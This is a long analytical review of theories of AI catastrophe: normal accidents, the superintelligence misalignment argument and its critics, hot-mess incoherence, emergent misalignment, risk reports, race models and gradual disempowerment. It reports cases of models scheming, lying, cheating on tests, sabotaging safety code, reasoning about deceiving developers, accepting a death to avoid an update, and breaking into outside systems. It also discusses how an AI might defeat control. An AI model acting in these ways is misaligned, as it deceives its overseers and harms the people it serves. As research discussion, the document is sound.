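*Organisational accidents and resilient organisations*, by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes six perspectives on accidents. It applies Perrow's perspective to a train collision at Åsta in 2000, which killed 19 people, and to a gas blow-out on the Snorre A oil platform in 2004. Rail transport is on the linear side of Perrow's chart, so Åsta should have been a component failure accident. If an analyst can still explain it well in Perrow's terms, that is a reason to doubt either the chart or the value of such explanations as evidence.

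These comparisons show that a skilled analyst can fit several models to one accident, so a good fit is little evidence for one model over another. Investigators choose a model partly for convenience, which is reasonable if the model helps them find things to repair. A stronger comparison would have many analysts work independently and record the recommendations they made using each model, then check whether following those recommendations reduced later accidents.

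### Normal accidents in AI

Matthijs Maas argued in 2018 that AI systems are prone to normal accidents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises the reasons: the systems are complex and opaque, they interact quickly, their designers have competing objectives, and developers race each other. It suggests remedies such as making AI easier to interpret, limiting its autonomy and speed, and keeping it out of some important functions.

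Complexity, opaqueness and speed correspond well to Perrow's two properties, but competing objectives and races do not. Those are forms of production pressure, and Perrow holds that the typical system accident happens without such pressure. Pressure can still add to the small failures that might interact, but an accident that results from a developer skipping a safety test to beat a rival is preventable, not normal in Perrow's sense. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) keeps this distinction, noting that Perrow contrasted Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl with normal accidents.

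*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that giving AI a larger role in a system makes the system harder to understand and so leads to more normal accidents. That is plausible but not inevitable. At Three Mile Island, the computer's printout was at one point an hour and a half behind events, and a program that compared every reading at once might have found the open valve in minutes. Dietterich's view in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) is closer to that of the high-reliability researchers. He argues that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI together must function as a high-reliability organisation.

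Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set a stricter standard in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which examines how AI might cause extinction or a similar catastrophe. They require a separate argument for every step from the initial failure to the final outcome. In their view, anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment must describe the relevant interactions, not just call the deployment complex.

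The hospital's discharge software could illustrate such an account. Suppose a pharmacy program stops a patient's drug orders as soon as the software proposes a discharge date. A doctor postpones the discharge, but nothing restarts the orders, and the patient misses two days of heart medicine. This account identifies the programs, the record they share and the missing connection. Staff can test it by postponing the discharge of a made-up patient, and can loosen the coupling by making the pharmacy program keep orders active until the patient leaves.

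Every program in this example did what its designers specified. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies Leveson's approach to such cases and argues that people trying to make AI safe often confuse safety with better performance. AUC is the standard measure of discrimination, and the NEO-READY model scored 0.90 on it, but discharge software could score a perfect 1 and still leave the patient without medicine.

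A rival account blames accidents on people gradually getting used to problems. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that before the Challenger disaster, NASA had come to accept damage to the shuttle's seals because earlier flights had survived it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that this applies especially to new technologies, where safety standards develop alongside deployment and there is no past experience to base them on. If Vaughan's process is at work, logs should record staff making more and more exceptions to a rule before an accident, whereas accidents caused by complexity and tight coupling should also happen where everyone follows the rules.

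### What a test on AI systems would measure

Researchers would have to rate each deployment's complexity and coupling before they knew its accident history. For complexity, they could count how many programs can change the same record and how many of those changes a supervisor can see. For coupling, they could measure how long people have to correct an error before its first irreversible effect, and check whether another program or person could take over.

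They would also need to measure accidents per task, counting the tasks on which nothing went wrong. Public reports are a poor basis for this, since *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) identifies gaps between how different frameworks define, monitor and report incidents. A company that monitors its systems closely may report more accidents than a careless one.

Software allows an experiment that would be impossible with reactors. A developer could randomly assign simulated office tasks to four versions of a system. The versions would differ in how many programs interact and whether there is a delay between their actions. Suppose the simple, slow version has 100 accidents in 100,000 tasks, and adding either complexity or speed alone doubles this to 200. If the two effects multiply, the complex, fast version should have about 400. Perrow's theory implies many more, say 800, and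 most of the extra accidents should disappear when the developer replays the task with any one of the failures removed.

The developer could then replace every program with one that makes half as many errors. Accidents caused by a single error should fall by about half. Those that need two errors should fall by about three quarters if the errors are independent, but by less if the programs are copies of the same model and tend to err together. Accidents in which every program works as specified, like the one in the hospital pharmacy, should hardly fall.

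## The argument that advanced AI will pursue goals nobody chose

In a normal accident, small failures combine into a disaster that nothing in the system was aiming at. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are more worried about a system with its own aims. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about *superintelligence*, or AI far better than people at almost all mental work. They argue that if anyone builds it with methods like today's, it will pursue aims its developers never chose, and everyone will die as a side effect. This single-cause theory is unusually broad because it attributes both the odd behaviour of current chatbots and a future extinction to the way developers train AI.

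### Five premises

The book relies heavily on parables, so readers reconstruct its argument in slightly different ways. Most versions begin with the premise that training selects for behaviour rather than aims. The training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more common, whatever the model's reason for producing them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People came to want things that once helped them do so, such as sweet food and sex, and later invented ice cream and birth control.

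The next premise is that many aims fit the same behaviour. A chatbot that comforts a sad user might be aiming at the user's welfare, the user's approval or a cheerful tone. In ordinary conversations all three lead to much the same reply, so training can't distinguish between them. Such aims produce different behaviour only in unusual situations, as when researchers moved the coin and the agent went to where the coin used to be.

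Power is also useful for most goals, a claim known as *instrumental convergence*. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to write cheerful sentences can both do more with more computers, and neither can do anything once someone switches it off.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a capable enough system will win any conflict with humanity, and that we will get no second try. In their view, engineers can correct a misaligned system only until it becomes that capable, so every safeguard has to work by then.

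| Premise | What current models can show |
|---|---|
| Training selects behaviour, not aims | A good deal: researchers can train a model on one behaviour and see what else changes |
| Many aims fit the same behaviour | A good deal: researchers can build situations in which the aims lead to different actions |
| Most aims make power useful | Something: whether models seek access or resist shutdown, but not what they would do with a real chance of success |
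| A capable enough system will win | Very little |
| There is no second try | Only whether fixes for one generation of models still work on the next |

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each premise has a 90% probability given the ones before it, the probability of extinction by this route is 0.9⁵, or 59%. For that figure to reach 95%, each premise would need a probability of about 99%. According to a review in Lawfare, the book does not settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system.

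### From many aims to bad aims

Even if many aims fit a system's training, it doesn't follow that the system will probably have a bad one. *The problem* (2025), an introduction to the argument, which MIRI also published, draws that conclusion from the claim that most possible goals would be very bad for us. But the share of possible goals that are bad isn't the probability that training will produce a bad one. Suppose a program learns to tell cats from dogs on a thousand photographs and then labels ten new ones. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to label them, and only one is entirely right. Good programs often label all ten correctly, because training doesn't pick among the possibilities at random. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that training favours bad aims, or at least doesn't favour good ones.

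Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that advanced AI will pursue goals nobody chose. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that evolution can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so they think it is more like a person's upbringing than like evolution. They point out that children who grow up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will reliably condemn it too. S.K. answers in a line-by-line reply that many people who grow up where everyone condemns extramarital sex have it anyway. Both examples seem right, and they suggest that upbringing controls what people say they value more reliably than it controls what they do when tempted.

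A stronger objection is that evolution could not have given our ancestors the aim of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. Language models, by contrast, learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human writing before developers start rewarding anything. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that this makes these concepts more likely to shape the models' motivations. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system can have a concept without acting on it. Their best example is that ChatGPT can explain why nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, yet has encouraged them in long conversations. This is good evidence that knowing what developers want isn't enough to make a model do it, though they admit the model may lose track of what it knows after several hours.

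Carlsmith shares much of their worry about strange motivations but thinks they have the wrong kind of motivation in mind. If an AI wants the distant future to be a certain way and pursues this extremely hard, even a small flaw in what it wants could be disastrous. But developers could aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize control, whatever that would achieve, just as a person who would like more money may never consider robbing a bank. The refusal must hold in every dangerous situation the system actually meets, but it doesn't have to rest on human concepts. Carlsmith concedes that an AI with some long-term aims might look for a harmful plan that its refusals don't cover, and that strange motivations make it harder to predict when this would happen. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic at the time of writing, still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such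 refusals in AI systems smarter than people.

### One try or many

Barnett and colleagues deny that there is a sharp line between "before" and "after". Engineers made cars and planes safe by releasing them, noticing problems and correcting them, and language models have become much more obedient in the same way. They expect many systems to fall between a powerless AI and one that could defeat humanity, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others. They compare these systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world.

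*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* cites the history of space probes in response. NASA designed the Viking 1 lander so that engineers could correct its software from Earth. In 1982, when the lander had been on Mars for six years, an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could receive no further updates, so engineers could not correct the mistake, and NASA never regained contact. The essay also describes France's fortifications of the 1930s, which drew on hard experience from the previous war. Germany's invasion in 1940 was gradual, with battalions arriving one after another, but France had no time to learn from the first before the last arrived.

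These examples are a reply to the claim that gradual progress is enough. They don't show that progress in AI will be too fast to learn from, which depends on how long the intermediate period lasts compared with the time people need to find and fix a problem. Viking 1 is also an awkward example because it worked for six years. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway because it expects stronger rivals soon, and that its failure would warn us. But the essay argues that a system with a 95% chance would still be in a new situation.

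Developers can test part of this now. When they fix a fault in one model, they could publish a prediction of how often the same fix will fail in the next, stronger model. If fixes fail more often with each generation, that favours Yudkowsky and Soares, and if they last, it favours Barnett and colleagues.

### Alien drives and human drives

The book's online supplement offers evidence from existing models. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists six kinds of misbehaviour:

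- An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed, lied about its goals and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine of ten models were willing to let a person die to avoid an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard coding tasks.
- Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users towards delusion, psychosis and suicide.

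Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look just like what an "alien drives" theory predicts, and contrast it with the theory that AI is easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues think a "human drives" theory fits every item on the list better, because Hitler was a human being, and blackmail, cheating and flattery are human habits too. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that people hardly ever catch an AI plotting to kill everyone, though they consider such plots the most natural prediction of the "alien drives" theory. They conclude that a theory that makes testable predictions only about future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable".

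Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that builds environments for training AI agents, so they would lose a great deal if governments acted on the book. Yudkowsky and Soares have staked their reputations on the opposite view. Both facts are reasons to check how each side chose its examples, though neither makes an argument wrong.

S.K. replies that some quirks are hard to call human, such as GPT-4o's fascination with spirals. S.K. attributes Grok's outburst to an instruction not to avoid well-supported politically incorrect claims, and hardly any person would respond to that by impersonating Hitler. S.K. also thinks human drives would not be very reassuring, since they did not stop Germans from supporting the Nazis. S.K. explains the lack of plots by arguing that no known model could take over or survive on its own, so none has had a reason to try. If that is right, the lack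 of plots is about equally probable under either theory and doesn't help us choose between them.

The "human drives" theory also excludes very little. People murder, cheat and give away kidneys. If we call a behaviour human whenever some person has shown it, almost anything a chatbot could write will qualify, especially since chatbots learned to write from people. The "alien drives" theory has the same weakness. Its alien drives mostly coincide with helpfulness, so both a kind answer and a threat fit it. Neither side can therefore fault the other here, just as Ben and Carla couldn't before the lake was full. But Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of extinction, and the list contains no prediction they made in advance.

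### Observations that would separate them

One promising clue in the supplement is that GPT-5 writes bad prose that other language models rate as delightful. Researchers could ask several models, and people from many countries and professions, to rate the same thousand passages. If the models' tastes come from human writing, they should resemble those of some group of people. If training has given the models strange tastes of their own, models from different companies might agree with each other more than with any human group. The raters would need to judge the passages without knowing who wrote them. The researchers would also have to choose the human groups beforehand, because otherwise someone who thinks AI drives come from humans could always find a small literary circle that likes the same prose.

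An experiment on the training data would be more informative. A developer could train two models in the same way, but remove stories of blackmail and rebellious machines from one model's training text. If models blackmail people because they imitate characters in human writing, the model trained without those stories should do it much less. If the reward is responsible, removing them should make little difference. If, for example, a large drop in blackmail has a 70% chance under the imitation explanation and a 20% chance under the reward explanation, a large drop would favour imitation by 3.5 to 1. The absence of a large drop would favour the reward by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7 to 1.

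Both sides would also have to count good behaviour. Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI treat strange incidents as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the absence of more incidents as evidence that it is easy. Leaving out good behaviour can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a model faces ten unusual situations, and in each the chance of misbehaviour is 30% if its drives are alien and 10% if they are not. It misbehaves once. Counting only that incident gives a ratio of 3 to 1 for alien drives. Including the nine situations where it behaved well multiplies that ratio by (0.7/0.9)⁹, which gives about 3 to 1 against.

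Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that friendly replies to ordinary questions shouldn't be counted, because developers trained the models to give such replies, whatever the models' drives. That is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to good behaviour in situations very different from those in training, and Carlsmith thinks there has been a fair amount of such behaviour.

Real deployments supply some of the missing denominator. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. The search found the four cases the company already knew about and no others as serious. All four happened in tests where a contractor had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. Four in 481 million is less reassuring than it sounds, because in most of those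 transcripts the model probably had no internet connection and no reason to break into anything. The useful figure would be the share of cases in which a model could have broken into an outside system and didn't.

Anthropic blames poor operational security for these incidents and a similar one at the UK AI Security Institute. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also names two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Both are common in people. Carlsmith had already observed that when models misbehave, they usually have reasons people can understand, such as finishing the task, and that no especially worrying case involved a really strange goal. This is some evidence against alien drives, but weaker evidence against the broader claim that developers get aims they didn't choose, since Anthropic presumably did not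 want a model that would break into a stranger's computer to finish a test.

### "Every goal" and "enough optimisation"

The argument contains a very strong version of Goodhart's law. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) use the name *extinction-level Goodhart's law* for the claim that virtually any goal we could specify, if pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the claim is true, but ask what a mathematical model or simulation would have to contain before we could use it to find out.

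Their method is easiest to see in their example of a rocket. Bob argues that Alice's rocket will miss the moon because the moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the moon stands still can't test his argument, however accurate it is in other ways. In the same way, each step of the argument about AI requires something of a model:

- Developers can't specify human values perfectly, so things like "human" and "harm" must be made of smaller parts in the model. A game with one button for "help" and one for "harm" is no use.
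- A flawed goal gives the AI reasons to take its surroundings apart for resources, so nearly everything in the model must be possible to take apart.
- People depend on those surroundings, so some outcome has to stand for human extinction. The game with the circling boat fails here, because the worst that can happen is a crash.
- The AI can get around restrictions, so the model needs at least one way to do that, such as people it can persuade, copies it can make of itself, restrictions it can physically dismantle, or effects its designers didn't foresee.

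The model must also be an honest attempt to represent the real world, and experts must be able to work out the best strategy in it if they want a proof. Each requirement makes a suitable model harder to find. Experts can solve a simple grid world, but it leaves out what the argument is about, and nobody could solve a simulation of the earth that includes everything. Testing the argument by building ever more powerful AI would create the risk in question. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real.

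We would expect to lack a proof whether or not AI is dangerous, so the lack of one is weak evidence that AI is safe and no evidence that it is dangerous. Kovarik and colleagues suggest dividing the question into parts and studying each in a simpler model.

The order of the words matters as well. Compare two claims about goals G and amounts of optimisation O:

- For every G there is an O that leads to extinction.
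- There is an O that leads to extinction for every G.

Even if every goal becomes dangerous at some amount of optimization, there may be no single amount that makes every possible goal dangerous. Suppose the dangerous amount is 10 units for a careless goal, 100 for a better one, 1,000 for a better one still, and so on without limit. The first claim is then true and the second is false, because a developer can stay safe at any given amount by improving the goal. Kovarik and colleagues define their law in the first, weaker way, and point out that the dangerous amounts may be out of reach.

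Even if the second claim were true, Yudkowsky and Soares would still need to show that the first superintelligence will exceed the dangerous amount for whatever goal its developers manage to give it, and that requires numbers. Neither the results on proxies with heavy-tailed errors nor the theorem that Neth examines provides them. The curves for over-optimised reward models do have a turning point, but the only harm beyond it is that people get worse answers.

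### The hot mess theory

Yudkowsky and Soares expect dangerous AI to pursue its aims consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), several of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, examine a rival theory in *The Hot Mess of AI*. According to this theory, as AI becomes more capable and takes on harder tasks, it will fail mostly by being inconsistent, so its failures will look more like industrial accidents than a plot.

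They measure this by giving a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and dividing its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Error-incoherence* is the fraction of a model's total error that comes from variance rather than bias. It is 0 when the model picks the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question every time, because all of that error is bias. It is higher when the wrong answers are scattered, and it reaches 1 when the mistakes cancel out on average.

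Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing real software, and answering questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. On all of these tasks, error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned longer or took more actions.

Long tasks are usually hard tasks, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task. The longer half of the attempts succeeded about as often as the shorter half, but their errors were substantially less consistent. Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging several answers helped, as theory predicts. With 32 answers, the variance falls to about 1/32 of that of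 a single answer, and the bias stays the same. But an agent can't average over repeated attempts when an action can't be undone, such as deleting a file.

In another experiment, they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. A survey in which people judged more intelligent creatures and organisations to be less coherent adds little evidence, because it measured opinions.

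Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares have a good answer, part of which comes from Hägele and colleagues themselves. Nearly all the tasks had a known right answer, and the rewards for them were probably not badly wrong. Hägele and colleagues worry that if the reward were bad, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. Their tasks were therefore unlikely to reveal the failure the book predicts. Scattered actions can also serve a steady aim, as when a chess master plays a different opening in each game and wins them all.

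Another problem with the measure is that it scores rare misbehaviour as highly incoherent, even when the misbehaviour is deliberate. Suppose a model does harm in a share h of test runs and no harm in the rest. The error is h, the squared bias is h² and the variance is h(1 − h), so error-incoherence is 1 − h. A model that deliberately betrayed its users in one run out of a hundred would therefore score 99%. In Anthropic's replications of its incidents, h was about 80% for Claude Mythos 5 and 30% for newer models. If we treat these runs as one task, error-incoherence rises from about 20% to 70%, although all we know is that the newer models did harm less often.

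This doesn't explain the finding about length, since the longer and shorter attempts succeeded about equally often, but it does make it risky to treat a high score as a sign that a model has no stable aims. The incidents of 2026 also don't fit the hot mess theory well, because some agents kept working towards one result for 34 hours or more. But those agents were pursuing the task people had given them, so they don't fit the alien drives theory well either. The models in the study date from 2025. Repeating it with current models, on tasks with a deliberately flawed reward, would test both theories much better.

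### One narrow fault, many kinds of misbehaviour

The best evidence that different kinds of AI misbehaviour share a cause comes from experiments that change one thing in training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight that they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, sometimes praising Nazis or proposing that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers, and a model trained on secure code did not change in this way.

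Models trained to give users insecure code without warning them also behaved badly on unrelated tasks, but a model trained on the same code did not when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The code alone was therefore not the cause. A common explanation is that the model learns what sort of character would give such an answer. Secretly sabotaging a stranger's program would suggest a malicious character, while helping a teacher would not.

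Anthropic found something similar with reward hacking, in research that Rogero and *Shallow Beliefs* both report. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. After learning to cheat, the model tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12% of attempts. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about deceiving its developers in about half its answers. When the researchers stated in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

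These results are stronger evidence than the list of six cases, because the researchers changed one factor and several others changed with it. If the faults were unrelated, training on insecure code should not have changed opinions about Nazis. The results also support the premise that training selects behaviour rather than aims, since nobody rewarded those opinions. But the shared cause looks less alien than the book suggests. A link between sabotage and Nazism makes sense in human stories, even though few careless programmers are Nazis, and a sentence in the prompt can weaken that link.

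The experiments have limits. The rate was about 6% instead of 20% on questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, and other models showed a weaker effect. Developers don't normally train a model on thousands of examples of sabotage. Anthropic's researchers gave their model knowledge of the cheats and chose tasks that allowed them, so their figures don't measure how often ordinary training produces this result.

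Yudkowsky and Soares accept the insecure-code result as mildly good news. If bad behaviours go together, good ones might too, and a developer could improve many at once. Another page of their supplement, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, gives two reasons not to expect much from this. The model's idea of goodness may only resemble the real thing, for example by giving too much weight to social approval. And a model that can play a good character may be just as able to play a bad one, so its behaviour depends on whatever determines which character it plays. The second reason fits the experiments well. Researchers could test it by training a model on one narrow virtue, such as admitting mistakes in code, and measuring how much pressure it takes to undo any wider improvement.

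### Late 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. Its stated limitations are that capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

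In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would expect. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

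Both sides of the dispute would expect limited models to pose little risk. Yudkowsky and Soares predict no catastrophe until a system is capable enough, and Barnett and colleagues predict none anyway, so another quiet year with limited models has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely favours either side. A clean result from a reliable search for hidden aims would be more informative. Suppose a developer trains twenty models, gives ten of them a secret aim, and asks auditors to examine all twenty without telling them which is which. If the auditors find nine of the ten and raise no false alarms, a new model without a secret aim is roughly ten times as likely to pass the audit as one with such an aim. The ratio would be lower if aims that arise by accident are harder to find than planted ones, or if the new model is much better at recognising an audit.

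There may be little time to develop such methods on models too weak to do great harm. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

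## Competition as the common cause of technological and AI harm

Even if developers learned to give AI systems exactly the aims they want, a company might still release a system before testing it properly because a rival was about to release one first. Perrow listed pressure to produce among the causes of preventable accidents, and Dung and Mai expect competing companies to avoid the most expensive alignment techniques. The popular version of this theory goes much further and attributes much of what is wrong with civilisation to competition.

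### Moloch

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave the theory its best-known form in the essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is a god that the Bible associates with child sacrifice, and Alexander takes the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He argues that competition can keep a system going even when everybody in it hates it. When people compete for one thing, someone will eventually find a way to get ahead by giving up another thing they value. The others then have to do the same or drop out. Everyone ends up in roughly the same relative position as before, but without the thing they gave up.

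Alexander applies this to 14 cases, including arms races, sweatshops, fish farms that pollute a shared lake, weak statistics in science, and cancer. He also lists four things that hold the process back: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination through laws or customs. He fears that technology will weaken these restraints. A coffee plantation has to treat its pickers tolerably while it needs them, but not after it buys robots to replace them. He hopes that a superintelligence with human values will one day end such competition.

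### The prisoner's dilemma and its neighbours

The standard model of such a trap is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose two countries each decide whether to arm. In this table, the first number is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gets one more point by arming, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore arm and get 2 points each, although each would have got 3 if neither had armed.

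Alexander's fish farms are a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, minus $1 for every farm that pollutes the lake. A filter that stops a farm's pollution costs $300 a month. If k other farms pollute, a farm earns 700 − k dollars with a filter and 999 − k without one. A farm always earns $299 more without a filter, so no farm uses one and they all earn nothing, when each could have earned $700 if they had all used filters.

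Other cases on the list need different models. If each country arms only because it fears the other, holding back together is worth 4 to each and arming alone is worth 3, so neither wants to arm if it trusts the other not to. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, and inspections that reassure both sides may solve it without penalties. Alexander's scientists seem to be in a stag hunt too, since he thinks they would adopt better statistics if everyone else did. The leading journals could perhaps solve that problem by changing their rules on the same day.

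Cancer doesn't involve choices. If mutant cells leave 10% more descendants per generation than normal ones, they will grow from 1% to 99% of the cells in just under 100 generations. Promises and penalties can't influence a cell, although the immune system can kill it.

Alexander's cases therefore resemble each other more in their structure than in the process that causes them, and "Moloch" does badly on the substitution test. "Prisoner's dilemma" does better because it implies that a large enough penalty for defecting will produce cooperation, and that reassuring each party that the others will cooperate won't be enough on its own.

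*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic and that things look much better if we assume people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. If this means that a farmer values a neighbour's dollar at 5 cents, it isn't enough to save the lake. Going without a filter costs the other 999 farms $999, which the farmer would count as about $50, far less than the $299 he gains. Farmers would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents before using a filter seemed worthwhile.

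The essay has a stronger argument, that repeated dealings favour cooperation. Suppose that each country in the table holds back until it catches the other arming, and then arms for good. Cheating gains a country 1 point at once but costs it 1 point in every round after its rival finds out. If there is a probability p of another round, and the rival notices cheating with probability d, holding back pays when

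d ≥ (1 − p)/p.

When another round is 90% likely, rivals can sustain cooperation even if they notice only 11% of defections. When it is 60% likely, they have to notice 67%, and below 50% even perfect detection isn't enough. So the same payoffs can lead to an arms race or a lasting peace, depending on how likely another round is and how often rivals notice defections.

### A race to build AI first

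*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could gain by changing only its own safety level.

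The surprising result is that the teams are safest when they know least. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Two teams that know nothing about either team's capability each have an even chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly would raise that chance, but the added risk of disaster cancels out the benefit, so both choose full safety. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has less reason to be careful, because its safety level matters only if it wins. Each team chooses a safety level of half its capability, so one with a capability of 1 accepts a 50% risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, a leader that is too careful lets its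 rival overtake it, so it sets its safety level equal to its lead. A lead of 0.2 then means an 80% risk of disaster.

Secrecy between teams isn't always better than openness. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the risk is 50% if they know nothing, 78% if each knows only its own capability, and 67% if everything is public.

The model has only one race and one winner, and the teams can't make agreements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a different model, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities do harm in this model because they make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. The firms race for ever if the risk of disaster is low, but a high risk rules this out. The models probably give different results for hidden capabilities because the firms can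 respond to each other over time, whereas the teams choose once. A government deciding whether AI companies should disclose their progress would first have to know which model is closer to its situation.

Armstrong and colleagues' explanation of why weak teams take risks has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in each round of a game, and falling behind drove them to take the unsafe option. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The players were individuals in a short game, so the result may not apply to companies, which also have lawyers, regulators and customers to consider.

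### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process that requires neither a sudden winner nor an AI that plots against anyone. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but not automatically.
2. They do so partly because people steer them, for example by voting and shopping, and partly because they need people's work and thought.
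3. As AI replaces human work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Harm spreads between systems, as when companies use their wealth to shape laws.
6. People may end up unable to influence what happens to them, or even to meet their basic needs.

Competition drives the third step. A company that insists on human oversight may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals.

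Kulveit and colleagues' best evidence comes from *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Such governments depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But Norway found oil in 1969 and is still a democracy, which suggests that institutions can survive this kind of income if they are already strong when it arrives. Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so it has never faced the situation they describe. But that also means no existing country can show how far the process would go.

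One objection is that states, markets and culture keep each other in check. Kulveit and colleagues reply that their influence on each other can also do harm. For example, tobacco companies used their money to sway both governments and public opinion. Some remedies also move the problem elsewhere. If a state taxes AI companies to support everyone who has lost their job, citizens depend on a state that no longer needs them.

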